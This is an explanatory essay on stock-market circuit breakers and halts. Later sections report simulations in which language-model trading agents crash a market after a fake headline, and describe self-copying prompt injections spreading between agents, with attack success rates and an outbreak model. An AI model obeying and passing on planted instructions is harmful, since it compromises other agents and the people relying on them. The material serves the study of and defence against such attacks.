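China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it on the fourth trading day, after it closed the stock market twice. The rule may have caused some of the selling it was meant to stop, because traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins. Halts can also do harm when trading restarts badly, or when selling moves to markets that are still open.

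### Selling early to avoid a halt

In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), Subrahmanyam set out the usual explanation for the magnet effect. He argued that traders who expect a halt trade earlier than would otherwise suit them, which makes prices swing more.

Suppose a fund has to sell 1,000 shares by the end of the day. If it sold them all at once, it would push the price down and lose an average of $1 a share compared with the current price, or $1,000 in total. If it sold 500 now and 500 in the afternoon, after new buyers had arrived, it would lose only 50 cents a share, or $500 in total. So it would normally wait until the afternoon to sell the second half.

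But suppose the price is close to a halt threshold. If trading stops before the afternoon, the fund will be stuck with 500 shares, which would cost it $1,250 because it needs the money today. If p is the probability of a halt, the average cost of waiting, in dollars, is:

250 + 250(1 − p) + 1,250p = 500 + 1,000p

Selling everything now costs the fund $1,000, so it should do that if it thinks a halt is more likely than not. Its sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which makes a halt more likely and gives other sellers a reason to hurry too. The price can reach the threshold this way without any news about the company.

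The size of the rush depends on how much it costs to be stuck. If that cost were below $750 in this example, the fund would wait even if it knew a halt was coming. A five-minute pause should therefore cause much less early selling than a rule that closes the market until the next day.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) reached a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* without assuming that anyone has to sell. In their model, two investors disagree about how much a stock will pay out. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy more of the stock, and the price lies between their two valuations, closer to that of the richer investor. If the price falls by a set percentage, the market closes for the rest of the day.

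The optimist has to sell early enough to repay any debt before trading stops, because an investor with borrowed money could lose everything if the news gets worse while the market is closed. Somebody has to own the shares the optimist sells, and the pessimist will take on enough of them only at a price that looks fair to a pessimist. At the threshold for a halt, the price therefore depends entirely on the pessimist's valuation, even if the pessimist owns very little of the market.

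As the price approaches the threshold, bad news lowers the price in two ways. The stock will probably pay out less, and the price moves away from the average of the two valuations toward the lower one. In the researchers' main example, the payout has a daily volatility of 3 percent, the threshold is a 5 percent fall, and the optimist starts with 90 percent of the wealth. Without a circuit breaker, the stock's volatility never goes much above 3.2 percent. With one, volatility at the threshold reaches 6 percent if a quarter of the day has passed, but only 4.5 percent if three-quarters has passed, when a halt would close the market for less time.

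The model leaves out most of the reasons for having a halt. Its investors never panic, they all see the same news, and there is a buyer at some price whenever the market is open. The researchers chose these assumptions to measure the costs of a halt in a market that works well. Even there, the circuit breaker had some benefits, making very large daily price ranges less likely and stopping investors with mistaken beliefs from losing more money on them. But the model can't measure the benefit of a halt when buyers have disappeared, as they did in 2010, so it can't show whether that benefit outweighs the costs of halting.

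The published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) added a test against real data. It used trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from its next halt threshold (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). As the market neared the threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading volume grew, and sharp falls became more likely.

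This fits the model, but the distance to a threshold is closely related to how far the market has already fallen that day. Volatility tends to be high on days with large falls whether or not a halt is near, so the pattern doesn't show that fear of a halt caused the volatility.

### China's four days

China's circuit breaker was tied to the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the index fell 5 percent from the previous close, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 percent. On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both thresholds. After the halt, it fell from the first to the second in seven minutes, according to Chen and colleagues. On January 7 it reached both again, and trading ended for the day within half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

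The small gap between the thresholds made early selling attractive. Once the index had lost 5 percent, a further fall of about 2.1 percent would close the market. The 15-minute halt was meant to give investors time to think, but anyone who had to sell that day could use it to realize that the next few minutes of trading might be their last chance to sell.

Wang, Kim and colleagues concluded in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilize the market. That doesn't prove the halts made the fall worse, since investors may have had other reasons to sell, and a 5 percent fall was not especially unusual in such a volatile market. If daily price changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percent, the figure in the model, the price will be down 5 percent at some point on about one day in ten, even without a magnet effect. With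 a standard deviation of 1 percent, it would almost never fall that far.

Hui Chen, who helped develop the model, told Vereckey that the threshold should depend on how volatile a market normally is, so China should have chosen a wider one than the United States. In the model, the rule itself makes large falls more likely, so regulators will underestimate how often prices will reach a threshold if they rely on data from before the rule existed.

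The drawback of wider thresholds, though, is that a crash may not reach them, as happened in May 2010. Chen also suggests looking for direct signs that a market has stopped working, rather than relying on the price alone. He saw no obvious signs of this as the American market approached its halts in March 2020, and thinks the market would probably have been fine without them. CME's Stop Logic was closer to what he suggests.

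### Evidence against a magnet effect

Other evidence suggests that traders do not always rush to trade before a halt. They seem to have held back before the March 2020 halts. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes* (Cui and Gozluklu, 2016) reports that Brogaard and Roshak found similar behavior under the single-share pauses that followed the Flash Crash, with well-informed traders trading less aggressively when a pause was possible.

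Subrahmanyam proposed a reason for this in 1997. A trader with private information wants to finish trading before others learn it, and a halt would interfere with that. A large order might trigger a halt, so the trader sends smaller orders instead.

Subrahmanyam's *Stock market circuit breakers*, a later review for the British government, describes mixed results from older research. In a laboratory experiment, Ackert, Church and Jayaraman found that participants traded faster as the price approached a trigger. McMillan studied price limits on American index futures in October 1989 and found some evidence of a magnet effect before one limit, but the opposite effect before another limit less than two weeks later. Santoni and Liu found that everyday volatility did not change significantly after American exchanges adopted circuit breakers, though prices are far from a threshold on most days.

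In theory, a halt can also prevent a rush to sell. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) models traders who sell only because they fear that there will be no buyers later. If they all have this fear, they all sell, and buyers can't absorb the sales. A well-chosen circuit breaker limits how much traders can sell in the rush, which can prevent it from starting. Whether a halt makes early selling worse therefore depends partly on whether traders fear the halt more than they fear each other's selling.

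The length of the halt probably explains some of the disagreement. The recent American halts were short, while China's second threshold closed the market until the next day. The Chinese case looks most like a magnet effect, and it is also where being unable to trade would have cost the most. This is only a reasonable guess, because there are just two days of data.

### August 24, 2015

Even an unexpected halt can cause trouble when it ends. On Monday, August 24, 2015, American markets opened after a sell-off in Asia. The S&P 500 fund SPY opened 5.2 percent down, was 7.8 percent down by 9:35 a.m., and was back above its opening price by 9:40. These figures come from the SEC staff note *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), which is summarized in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

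The limit up-limit down rule paused trading 1,278 times on August 24. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of those pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. About 80 percent of such products had no pauses.

The New York Stock Exchange opens its shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies listed there. Other exchanges were already trading the rest, but without the opening auction that normally gives traders a price they trust. Trading in some of the shares that had opened was then paused.

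Pauses in individual shares made it hard to value the funds that held them. Suppose a fund holds equal amounts of ten shares, and four of them have no reliable price. If each of those four could be worth up to 20 percent less than it seems, the fund could be worth up to 8 percent less. A cautious arbitrageur will buy the fund only near the bottom of that range. Even then, the arbitrageur can't complete the usual trade, which is to buy the fund and sell its shares, because nobody can sell a paused share. The fund's price can therefore fall well below the value of its shares.

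WisdomTree's *ETFs* (2016) blames repeated pauses in American shares for some of this confusion. It compares the affected funds with WisdomTree's own fund of Japanese shares, which traded in an orderly way even though the Tokyo market was closed. Those shares all had a clear closing price, and traders could estimate where they would open next. WisdomTree sells such funds, so it has an interest in blaming the pauses, but the comparison is useful. Traders may cope better with a fully closed market than with one where shares keep stopping and starting.

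Missing share prices can't be the whole explanation. Nadig (2015) points out in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* that a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 fell as far below the value of its holdings as a large S&P 500 fund did. The Nasdaq-100 contains no shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and all the Nasdaq shares had opened on time.

Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, looked for what the paused funds had in common. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest, and those that lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as those that lost the least. The funds that normally moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that moved least closely, perhaps because people who wanted to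 get out of American shares quickly sold those funds first. Heavy selling and a shortage of buyers would have pushed these prices down even without the pauses.

The pauses may have slowed the recovery, however, because the rule applied to rises as well as falls. Nadig reports that 60 percent of the pauses came when prices were rising from their lows. Suppose a fund has fallen from $40 to $30 by mistake, and buyers return. With a ceiling 5 percent above the current price, trading pauses at $31.50. If each auction reopens the fund at the ceiling and buyers immediately push it to the next one, trading pauses five times, for a total of 25 minutes, before the fund can reach $40. The bands were twice as wide during the first 15 minutes of that morning, and an auction can move the price past the ceiling, so a real recovery could involve fewer pauses.

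The late openings also disabled the market-wide halt, which required a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500. S&P Dow Jones Indices calculated the index from prices on each share's listing exchange, and it used Friday's closing price for any share that had not yet opened there. The official index therefore fell only 5.2 percent, while the value of SPY's holdings, calculated from trades on all exchanges, fell 8 percent.

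### Repairing the restart

The exchanges had no agreed way to restart trading in a share, though they had agreed on how to stop it. ICI's *Traders, Start Your Engines* explains that some exchanges sent waiting orders back to brokers during a pause, while others held them until the listing exchange reopened. NYSE Arca, which lists many funds, used a reopening auction with collars, which limited how far the auction price could be from the last price, while other exchanges set the reopening price in different ways. Trading in some shares and funds paused again within a minute.

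Collars prevent absurd auction prices, but they can cause repeat pauses if they are too tight. Suppose a fund pauses at $38, and most buyers would pay only $30. If the collar allows no auction price below $36, a few buyers pay $36 and most sellers are left with unsold shares. As soon as trading restarts, those sellers push the price down to the next floor, and the fund pauses again.

Until the SEC approved changes in 2017, other venues could restart trading after ten minutes even if the listing exchange had not reopened the share. Under the Twelfth Amendment to the plan, according to the Federal Register, a pause continues until the listing exchange has reopened trading. The other venues therefore have an auction price to work from.

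NYSE Arca also changed its auction rules. The SEC expected that orders left over from an auction would be less likely to set off another pause, because their prices would fall within the allowed trading range. Another amendment required the central data processor to publish the auction's reference price, its price collars and how many times the exchange had extended the auction, according to the Federal Register. Traders could then see why a stock was still halted and at what prices it might reopen.

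These changes address the confusion after a pause, but they mean that nobody else can trade a share if the listing exchange has trouble reopening it.

### Selling moves to what is still open

If a halt covers only part of a market, sellers can go elsewhere, as they did when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in 2010. Subrahmanyam showed that traders may move even if the halt will stop every market. In his model, a share trades in a large market and a smaller one, and a halt stops both. Traders who expect a halt move to the smaller market beforehand. Prices then become calmer in the large market and more volatile in the smaller one.

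A halt rule works less well when selling moves to other markets and the trigger measures prices only in the main one. The selling continues, but the trigger detects less of it.

A halt in one product can also shift trading to another. In October 1989, price limits applied to index futures in Chicago while shares kept trading in New York. Moser found that share volume in New York then rose substantially, which may have added to the damage, according to Subrahmanyam's review.

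Cui and Gozluklu looked for spillovers from 54 trading pauses in the shares of large American companies between June 2010 and March 2013. They left out pauses caused by scheduled company announcements and similar news. For each paused share, they found others that arbitrageurs would probably trade along with it, such as shares whose prices had moved similarly. An arbitrageur might buy one share in such a pair and sell the other, expecting their prices to converge. If one is paused, the arbitrageur can adjust the position only by trading the other.

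During the pauses, trading volume and short-term volatility rose in these related shares compared with similar shares outside such strategies. This is good evidence that a sudden move and pause in one share affect others, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of the pause from that of the move. The related shares might have become more volatile even if the first share had kept trading, because its price had moved suddenly.

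The result can be reconciled with the European finding that trading on smaller venues fell when the main exchange halted a share. Those venues relied on the main exchange for the share's price, but a related share has its own price, so traders can keep trading it.

Nobody can halt trading on every cryptocurrency venue, so forced sales can continue as prices fall. Many crypto loans have automatic liquidation. For example, a borrower might put up tokens worth $150 as security for a $100 loan, and a program sells the tokens if their value falls to $120. That sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next borrower's liquidation, as with cascading stop orders.

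Vander Vos explains in *Mitigating Flash Crashes in DeFi* why a market-wide halt is infeasible in decentralized finance, where programs on a blockchain handle trades and loans without a central operator. No one controls all the trading venues, and many of the programs have no off switch and can't be changed after release. Developers could release a new version with a circuit breaker, but the old one would keep running. Traders who ignored a halt would also be hard to punish, since they trade under pseudonyms and can create as many new accounts as they like.

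Vander Vos, who works at the crypto company Circle, proposes building the halt into the token instead. Each token has a program that records who owns it and carries out transfers. If the price fell too far, this program would refuse all transfers for five minutes. Exchanges that need to transfer the token to complete a trade then couldn't do so, whether or not they agreed to the halt.

Vander Vos calls this freeze impossible to bypass, but that is true only of transfers of the token. People could still bet on its price through contracts that pay out in another currency, and a conventional crypto exchange could let customers trade the token on its own books without moving any on the blockchain. Traders could also sell other tokens. The freeze would block harmless transfers too, such as those of a borrower who wants to add collateral to a loan to avoid liquidation.

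The trigger is another weakness. The token's program needs a source of prices, and Vander Vos acknowledges that an attacker who compromised an outside price service could exploit it. Such an attacker might freeze the token at will. If the program checks prices only at intervals, it can miss a crash between checks. If the token exists on several blockchains, trading doesn't stop everywhere until a message reaches each one. The paper doesn't report any tests of its design.

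### When the harm is likely to exceed the benefit

A foreseeable threshold does the most harm when the halt is long and being unable to trade would seriously hurt many traders. China had both problems, and its two thresholds were close together. Keeping the threshold secret would make it harder to sell just before a halt, but traders might then fear a halt at any price, and outsiders could not easily check that the exchange had followed its own rule. Shortening the halt is simpler and gives traders less reason to sell before it starts.

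A partial halt matters most when the halted part supplies information to the part still running. In August 2015, the funds could trade, but the people who normally kept their prices accurate lacked some of the prices they needed to do so. If two markets are less closely connected, a halt in one may only move some trading to the other.

Even a short halt can lead to more halts if there is no agreed way to restart trading. CME's five-second pause in 2010 avoided most of these problems because it was hard to foresee, covered the whole E-mini market and ended with a standard auction.

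Some of the remedies conflict. A halt that covers every market leaves sellers nowhere else to trade, which gives them more reason to sell before it starts. A longer halt gives exchanges time to prepare an orderly restart, but it also raises the cost to traders who can't trade until it ends.

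## What happened when AI agents traded in a simulated market with halts?

At 1:07 p.m. New York time on April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. Share prices plunged for three minutes, and the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion, according to Reuters data in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. At 1:12 the Associated Press (2013) announced that the tweet was false, and prices quickly recovered. The index had fallen 0.93 percent, according to International Business Times, far short of the 7 percent drop that triggers a market-wide halt.

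Wang and Saxena blame automated systems that traded on the headline before anyone checked it. To find out how AI agents would react to such a headline, they measured how three language models respond to bad news. They then simulated a market with hundreds of agents whose decisions were modeled on those responses.

### How three models respond to bad news

The models were gpt-5.6-luna (Luna), deepseek-v4-flash (DeepSeek) and gemini-3.5-flash (Gemini). Each model received the same 108 market descriptions three times. Each description gave a stock's recent prices and a holding of 300 shares, and the model had to answer with one order to buy, sell or hold.

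The researchers varied the stock, the price change over the last five minutes (from −6 to +6 percent), and whether the agent had just bought its shares or was already down 3 percent on them. Half of the descriptions also included a headline with an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time the headline appeared, and Luna sold 77 percent of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding. The researchers also tested DeepSeek and Luna with a profit warning or a chief executive's resignation in place of the headline, and most of the sales still occurred.

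Without a headline, the models behaved differently. Luna never traded. If its holding was already losing money, DeepSeek sold after large falls, doing so in 89 percent of cases when the fall was 6 percent. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just bought its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money on them.

The researchers also replayed four real hoaxes, including the 2013 tweet. The others were a press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes in 2000, a tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account in 2022, and a report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023. This table shows how often each model sold:

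| Hoax | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna usually answered that the White House and Pentagon reports needed confirmation. The tweet in this test said "the President" instead of "Barack Obama". When the tweet used Obama's name, Gemini sold only 28 percent of the time, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. The event was probably in Gemini's training data, and recognizing it would not help against a new hoax.

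### The simulated market

The market trades one share for an hour, in steps of one second. The share is always worth $100, so any lower price is a mistake. Each second, the price changes by:

λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

Here λ is the price impact of one share. It starts at $0.0004 and can grow fivefold when prices become volatile, which imitates the loss of liquidity in 2010. Simulated value traders buy 80 shares per second for each dollar the price is below $100.

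If a program steadily sells 200 shares a second, the price should fall to $97.50, where the value traders also buy 200 a second. The price recovers once the program stops.

The researchers tested three shocks, each starting ten minutes into the hour:

| Shock | Fall in price without any agents |
|---|---|
| The fake headline about an SEC investigation | 0.1% |
| A program sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% |
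| A program sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, to imitate 2010 | 9.2% |

They then added up to 800 agents with 300 shares each. Each agent decides every 240 seconds, the time they had measured for TradingAgents, and the agents start at staggered times. The simulation draws each decision at random, with probabilities based on how often the language model bought or sold in similar conditions, rather than calling the model each time. The researchers ran each setting 50 times and counted a fall to at least 5 percent below $100 as a flash crash.

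### Crashes with and without an attacker

The fake headline caused a flash crash in 2 percent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92 percent of runs with 200, and all runs with 300 or more. The results for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these. With 400 agents, the price fell by an average of about 9.6 percent at its lowest point, whichever of the three models the agents used.

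The 400 agents together held 120,000 shares, the same number that the smaller program sold over ten minutes, but nearly all of their orders arrived within four. Evenly spaced sales of about 470 shares a second would push the price to about $94. The simulated price fell further, presumably because each agent sold its 300 shares in one order and rising volatility increased the price impact.

The price then recovered within minutes, as in 2010, but the agents' owners had sold at the bottom. With 400 agents, the owners ended up with 5.2 percent less than if they had kept their shares. An attacker who had bet on a fall before posting the headline would have profited without compromising any agent.

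Some agents also made the other two shocks worse, even without an attacker. Luna's agents had no effect, since Luna doesn't trade on price changes alone. DeepSeek's agents sold as prices fell, and 300 of them turned the smaller program's 2.6 percent fall into a flash crash in 94 percent of runs. In the 2010-scale crash, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2 to 17.3 percent, and 800 deepened it to 23.7 percent. With 400 Gemini agents, the fall was only 10.8 percent, partly because some of them bought.

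The selling spreads even though no agent has been compromised. Each DeepSeek agent is limiting its own losses, which is reasonable on its own, but together they sell faster than the value traders can buy.

### Why limit up-limit down did not start

The researchers added a version of limit up-limit down with a 5 percent band around the average price of the last five minutes. They tested the fake headline with 200 and 400 agents, 50 times for each model. Trading did not pause in any of the 300 runs.

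Suppose the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The last five minutes include one minute at $100 and four minutes averaging $96, so the reference price is $96.80 and the floor is $91.96. The share has lost 8 percent but still hasn't reached its floor. Even if a few large orders push it there, value traders only have to raise the price above the floor within 15 seconds to prevent a pause.

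With this rule in place, 400 DeepSeek agents still pushed the price down 8.2 percent after the headline without triggering a pause. The replayed hoaxes didn't trigger one either, in 1,500 runs.

A real share as illiquid as the simulated one would probably have the wider 10 percent band, so a pause would be even less likely.

The rule did help in the crash on the scale of 2010, where prices fell faster. Trading paused about twice per run, and with 400 DeepSeek agents the price fell 12.9 percent with the rule and 17.3 percent without it.

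### Controls that worked, and one that caused a collapse

The researchers also tested three controls on the agents themselves. An order freeze stops all agents from trading for ten minutes if the price drops unusually far within a minute. A loss limit caps each agent's holding at 300 shares and stops the agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent of the value of a full holding. A source check prevents agents from acting on a headline until a second source confirms it. The freeze and the loss limit are simple rules outside the language model, so they take effect without waiting for it to respond.

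This table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Control | Fake headline | Smaller sell program | Crash on the scale of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Limit up-limit down | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
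| *No agents in the market* | *0.1%* | *2.6%* | *9.2%* |

The order freeze is the best single control across the three shocks. After a headline, the loss limit acts later than the freeze because agents sell before they have lost anything, and 6 percent of headline runs still crashed. The source check works perfectly against the fake headline but doesn't stop agents from selling because the price is falling. It can also fail if one news outlet copies another. When it failed for half of 400 agents, the headline crashed the market in 88 percent of runs.

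A common alternative to the loss limit is a stop-loss, which sells the holding instead of stopping the agent. At the same 3 percent threshold, stop-losses made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because the forced sales trigger one another. If all 400 agents sell 300 shares each in the same second, the price drops by $48 even at the lowest price impact. The value traders are far too slow to prevent this.

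Stop-losses also bypassed the order freeze in the simulation. With both stop-losses and the freeze in place, the crash on the scale of 2010 became a collapse in all 150 runs. Wang and Saxena conclude that a loss limit for a population of agents should work as a kill switch. The drawback is that an agent's owner keeps the shares and bears any further losses on them, which is harder to accept when the bad news is true.

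In another test, the news was true and the share's real value fell by 8 percent. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10 percent below the new value. Their owners lost more by selling with everyone else than they would have by keeping their shares, although none of the simulated investors needed cash urgently. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1 percent of the new value.

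### What the freeze costs

The comparison makes the order freeze look better than it should, because its trigger is far more sensitive than that of limit up-limit down. The freeze takes effect when the price falls by more than three standard deviations of its normal one-minute movement, which in this market is only about 0.2 percent. Two agents selling 300 shares each in quick succession would move the price by 24 cents and could trigger the freeze.

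As a result, the freeze also stops agents when nothing is wrong. In an hour without a shock, it froze 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Each freeze lasted ten minutes, so the Gemini agents could not trade for about 24 minutes of the hour. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced the false halts to 0.2 per hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. Combined with the loss limit, the higher threshold still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of its size without agents.

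The freeze can trigger when a share falls just 0.2 percent because it stops only the agents, while the value traders keep buying. An exchange could hardly stop all trading after so small a fall. The freeze is therefore more like South Korea's sidecar than a full trading halt, and it doesn't need a reopening auction.

### Does the result hold up?

The researchers repeated the experiment with one setting changed at a time, using DeepSeek's decisions. These are some of the results without the agent controls:

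| Setting | Headline runs that crashed, 200 agents | Headline runs that crashed, 400 agents | Fall in the crash on the scale of 2010, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Decisions every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 35.9% |
| Twice as much buying by value traders | 0% | 100% | 8.6% |
| Price impact doesn't grow with volatility | 0% | 100% | 13.4% |
| Five kinds of investor | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |
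| Each agent has its own cycle, from 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |

Faster agents made the crash much deeper, because more of them sold before the value traders could absorb the earlier sales. With the freeze and the loss limit, the fall stayed at about 9 percent even when agents made decisions every minute.

The last row is the most important challenge to the headline result, because real agents don't share a decision cycle. When each simulated agent had its own cycle, the orders spread out, and 400 agents rarely crashed the market. Some of the difference may come from slower decisions, since the average cycle in this setting was 330 seconds. With 600 agents, the market still crashed in 97 percent of runs. Agents triggered by news could also sell closer together than agents on a timer.

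Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. With both changes, it takes more agents to cause a crash, but crashes can still happen.

That number also depends on the market's liquidity. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. This is about 1 percent of the agent accounts at Robinhood, but those accounts would all have to hold the same stock and decide as a single model does. A large company's shares may be much more liquid than the stock in this deeper market.

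Relying on stored decisions seems to be a smaller problem. In another test, Luna made a new decision for each agent during the ten minutes after the headline, using prices that the agents had already moved. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, as it did with stored decisions. DeepSeek's and Gemini's reactions to price changes are less certain. When the researchers resampled the models' answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the smaller program into a crash ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

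The simulated buyers are a more serious weakness. They know that the share is worth $100, never run out of money, and buy more as the price falls. In May 2010, many firms stopped buying because they no longer trusted the prices. In the simulation, the price always recovers once the selling stops, so any control that stops the agents in time will appear to work. The model also has only one share, so it can't show a crash spreading through funds and futures, or selling that moves to another market during a freeze.

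The experiment therefore gives good evidence that similar agents can crash a thin market together and that a pause designed for exchanges can miss it. It gives weaker evidence about how well a freeze would work in a real market, where some agents might not have one. The researchers tested partial coverage only for the source check.

### Agents that agree not to leave

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, studied whether agents can prevent a collapse by binding themselves in advance, rather than having a freeze imposed from outside. They tested seven language models in three simulated situations, and every participant in a run used the same model.

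In the bank run, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. The bank can repay everyone if they wait, but early withdrawals force it to sell assets at a discount. In the debt situation, eight lenders decide in turn whether to demand repayment from a borrower whose assets pay out later. In the crowdfunding situation, a project needs 14 of 15 investors to pledge money before a deadline.

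The researchers compared three kinds of commitment against a version with none. In the first kind, the bank, borrower or project founder could pay participants to commit. In the second, they could ask participants to commit without payment. In the third, participants formed their own coalition. The simulation enforced every commitment, so a depositor who had made one could not withdraw while it lasted. Participants could not cancel paid commitments early, but they could leave unpaid commitments and coalitions after giving notice.

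These are the failures in 35 runs of each version:

| Situation | No agreements | Paid commitments | Unpaid commitments | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 27 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Debt | 29 | 17 | 13 | 15 |
| Crowdfunding | 8 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

All three kinds of commitment reduced failures, but none worked best in every situation. Paying participants worked less well in the bank run and the debt situation, partly because the promised payments added to what the bank or borrower owed. Results also varied widely by model. DeepSeek's depositors never caused a bank to fail, even without agreements, while with one of the GPT models the bank failed in all five bank-run trials even when depositors could form a coalition.

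Timing mattered in all three situations. Of the 29 debt failures without agreements, 26 happened before the borrower's first assets had paid out. When participants committed more than 45 percent of the money within three rounds, 82 percent of runs succeeded, compared with 37 percent when they committed 10 percent or less. Early commitment may not have caused the success, because models less prone to panic may also commit sooner.

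Some of the improvement is automatic, since locked money can't be withdrawn. But depositors who had not committed also reported a lower probability of withdrawing, which stayed near 20 percent when a coalition was available and rose toward 53 percent without agreements. One depositor gave the total already committed as a reason to stay. Bongaerts and colleagues expect a well-chosen circuit breaker to provide this kind of reassurance, though Fu and colleagues did not test a halt.

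The failure rates don't predict how often real banks would fail, because the researchers chose conditions in which cooperation would succeed but failure was likely without it, and ran each model only five times per version. When they made conditions more favorable for four of the models, 17 of the 20 bank simulations without agreements still ended in failure.

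## How much time would a pause buy against a compromise that spreads between agents?

Buyers may return to a market during a trading halt, but infected AI agents stay infected until defenders clean or replace them. How much defenders can do during a pause depends on how far the infection had spread beforehand and how much it continues to spread.

### Two early demonstrations

The best-known simulation of such an infection is in *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran up to one million agents built on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images and text. Each agent kept an album of images from its recent chats. In every round, the researchers paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album and asked the other about it. The other answered and added the image to its own album.

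The researchers then put a doctored image into one agent's album. They had designed it so that an agent would pick it whatever the topic, ask a harmful question about it and get a harmful answer. Without further intervention, nearly all of the million agents were compromised after 27 to 31 rounds. According to the researchers' equations, if every exposure succeeds and no agent recovers, reaching a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than reaching a million.

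The length of a round depends on the agents. If a round took four minutes, about as long as TradingAgents needs for one decision, 31 rounds would take about two hours. At ten seconds a round, they would take about five minutes.

*Prompt Infection* (2024) demonstrated the same kind of spread with text, using a prompt that makes each agent copy it into its messages to other agents. In most of the tests, self-copying prompts did more damage than ordinary injected prompts. They also spread through simulated societies and games, especially when nothing protected the agents' memory.

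Both demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but they are old for this field and give little evidence of how often it would compromise a current model. Their setups were also simpler than real deployments, where agents don't chat with randomly chosen partners in synchronized rounds.

### When one compromised agent starts an outbreak

Wang and Saxena use test results from newer models to estimate when an infection grows. They calculate the reproduction number R, the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises, as:

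R = k × p

Here k is the fan-out, the number of agents that read one agent's output, and p is the probability that a reader follows the planted instructions and passes them on. The infection shrinks with each generation and dies out if R is below 1, but it can keep growing until few uncompromised agents are left if R is above 1.

Their values for p come from prompt injection tests, including LivePI, which measures how often a model obeys instructions hidden in material it reads. Attacks succeeded 10.7 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model in LivePI.

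| Model | Success rate of attacks | Readers needed for R above 1 | Chance of an outbreak with 5 readers | With 10 readers | With 20 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 10 | 0% | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 4 | 57% | 95% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 4 | 67% | 97% | Over 99% |

With 20 readers and a success rate of 10.7 percent, R is 2.14. With ten readers and 29.6 percent, it is 2.96.

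An infection can die out by luck even when R is well above 1. In the first case there is a 10 percent chance that all 20 readers of the first agent resist. Longer chains can fail too. Let q be the probability that an infection started by one agent eventually dies out. For that to happen, each reader must either resist or start a chain that dies out in turn, so:

q = (1 − p + pq)^k

For p = 0.107 and k = 20, the smallest solution is about 0.15, which leaves an 85 percent chance of an outbreak.

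These estimates are probably too high for the attacks tested, because the tests counted agents that obeyed an instruction, whether or not they would have passed it on. If only half of those agents passed it on, R in the first case would fall from 2.14 to 1.07. But attacks can also succeed more often than those in the table. In separate tests, adaptive attacks succeeded 63.3 percent of the time against GPT-5.4 and 92.6 percent of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. At those rates, two readers per message are enough for an outbreak.

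The formula assumes that the readers respond independently and that the chains don't overlap, so it describes only the early spread. Wang and Saxena list measuring R on real channels as future work.

The speed of the spread depends as much on how many agents read each message (k) as on how hard the model is to fool. In StockAgent, one of the designs reviewed, every agent reads every forum post, so k grows with the number of agents. Making the model ten times harder to fool doesn't slow the spread if ten times as many agents read each message.

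### A four-hour pause, worked through

R measures growth per generation, not per minute. A separate logistic model can estimate the timing of an outbreak. In that model, growth is exponential at first and slows as uncompromised agents become scarce.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, one of a million agents is compromised at the start. The number of compromised agents initially doubles every five minutes, and none recovers. In a logistic model, the ratio of compromised to sound agents keeps doubling at that pace, which makes the shares easy to calculate.

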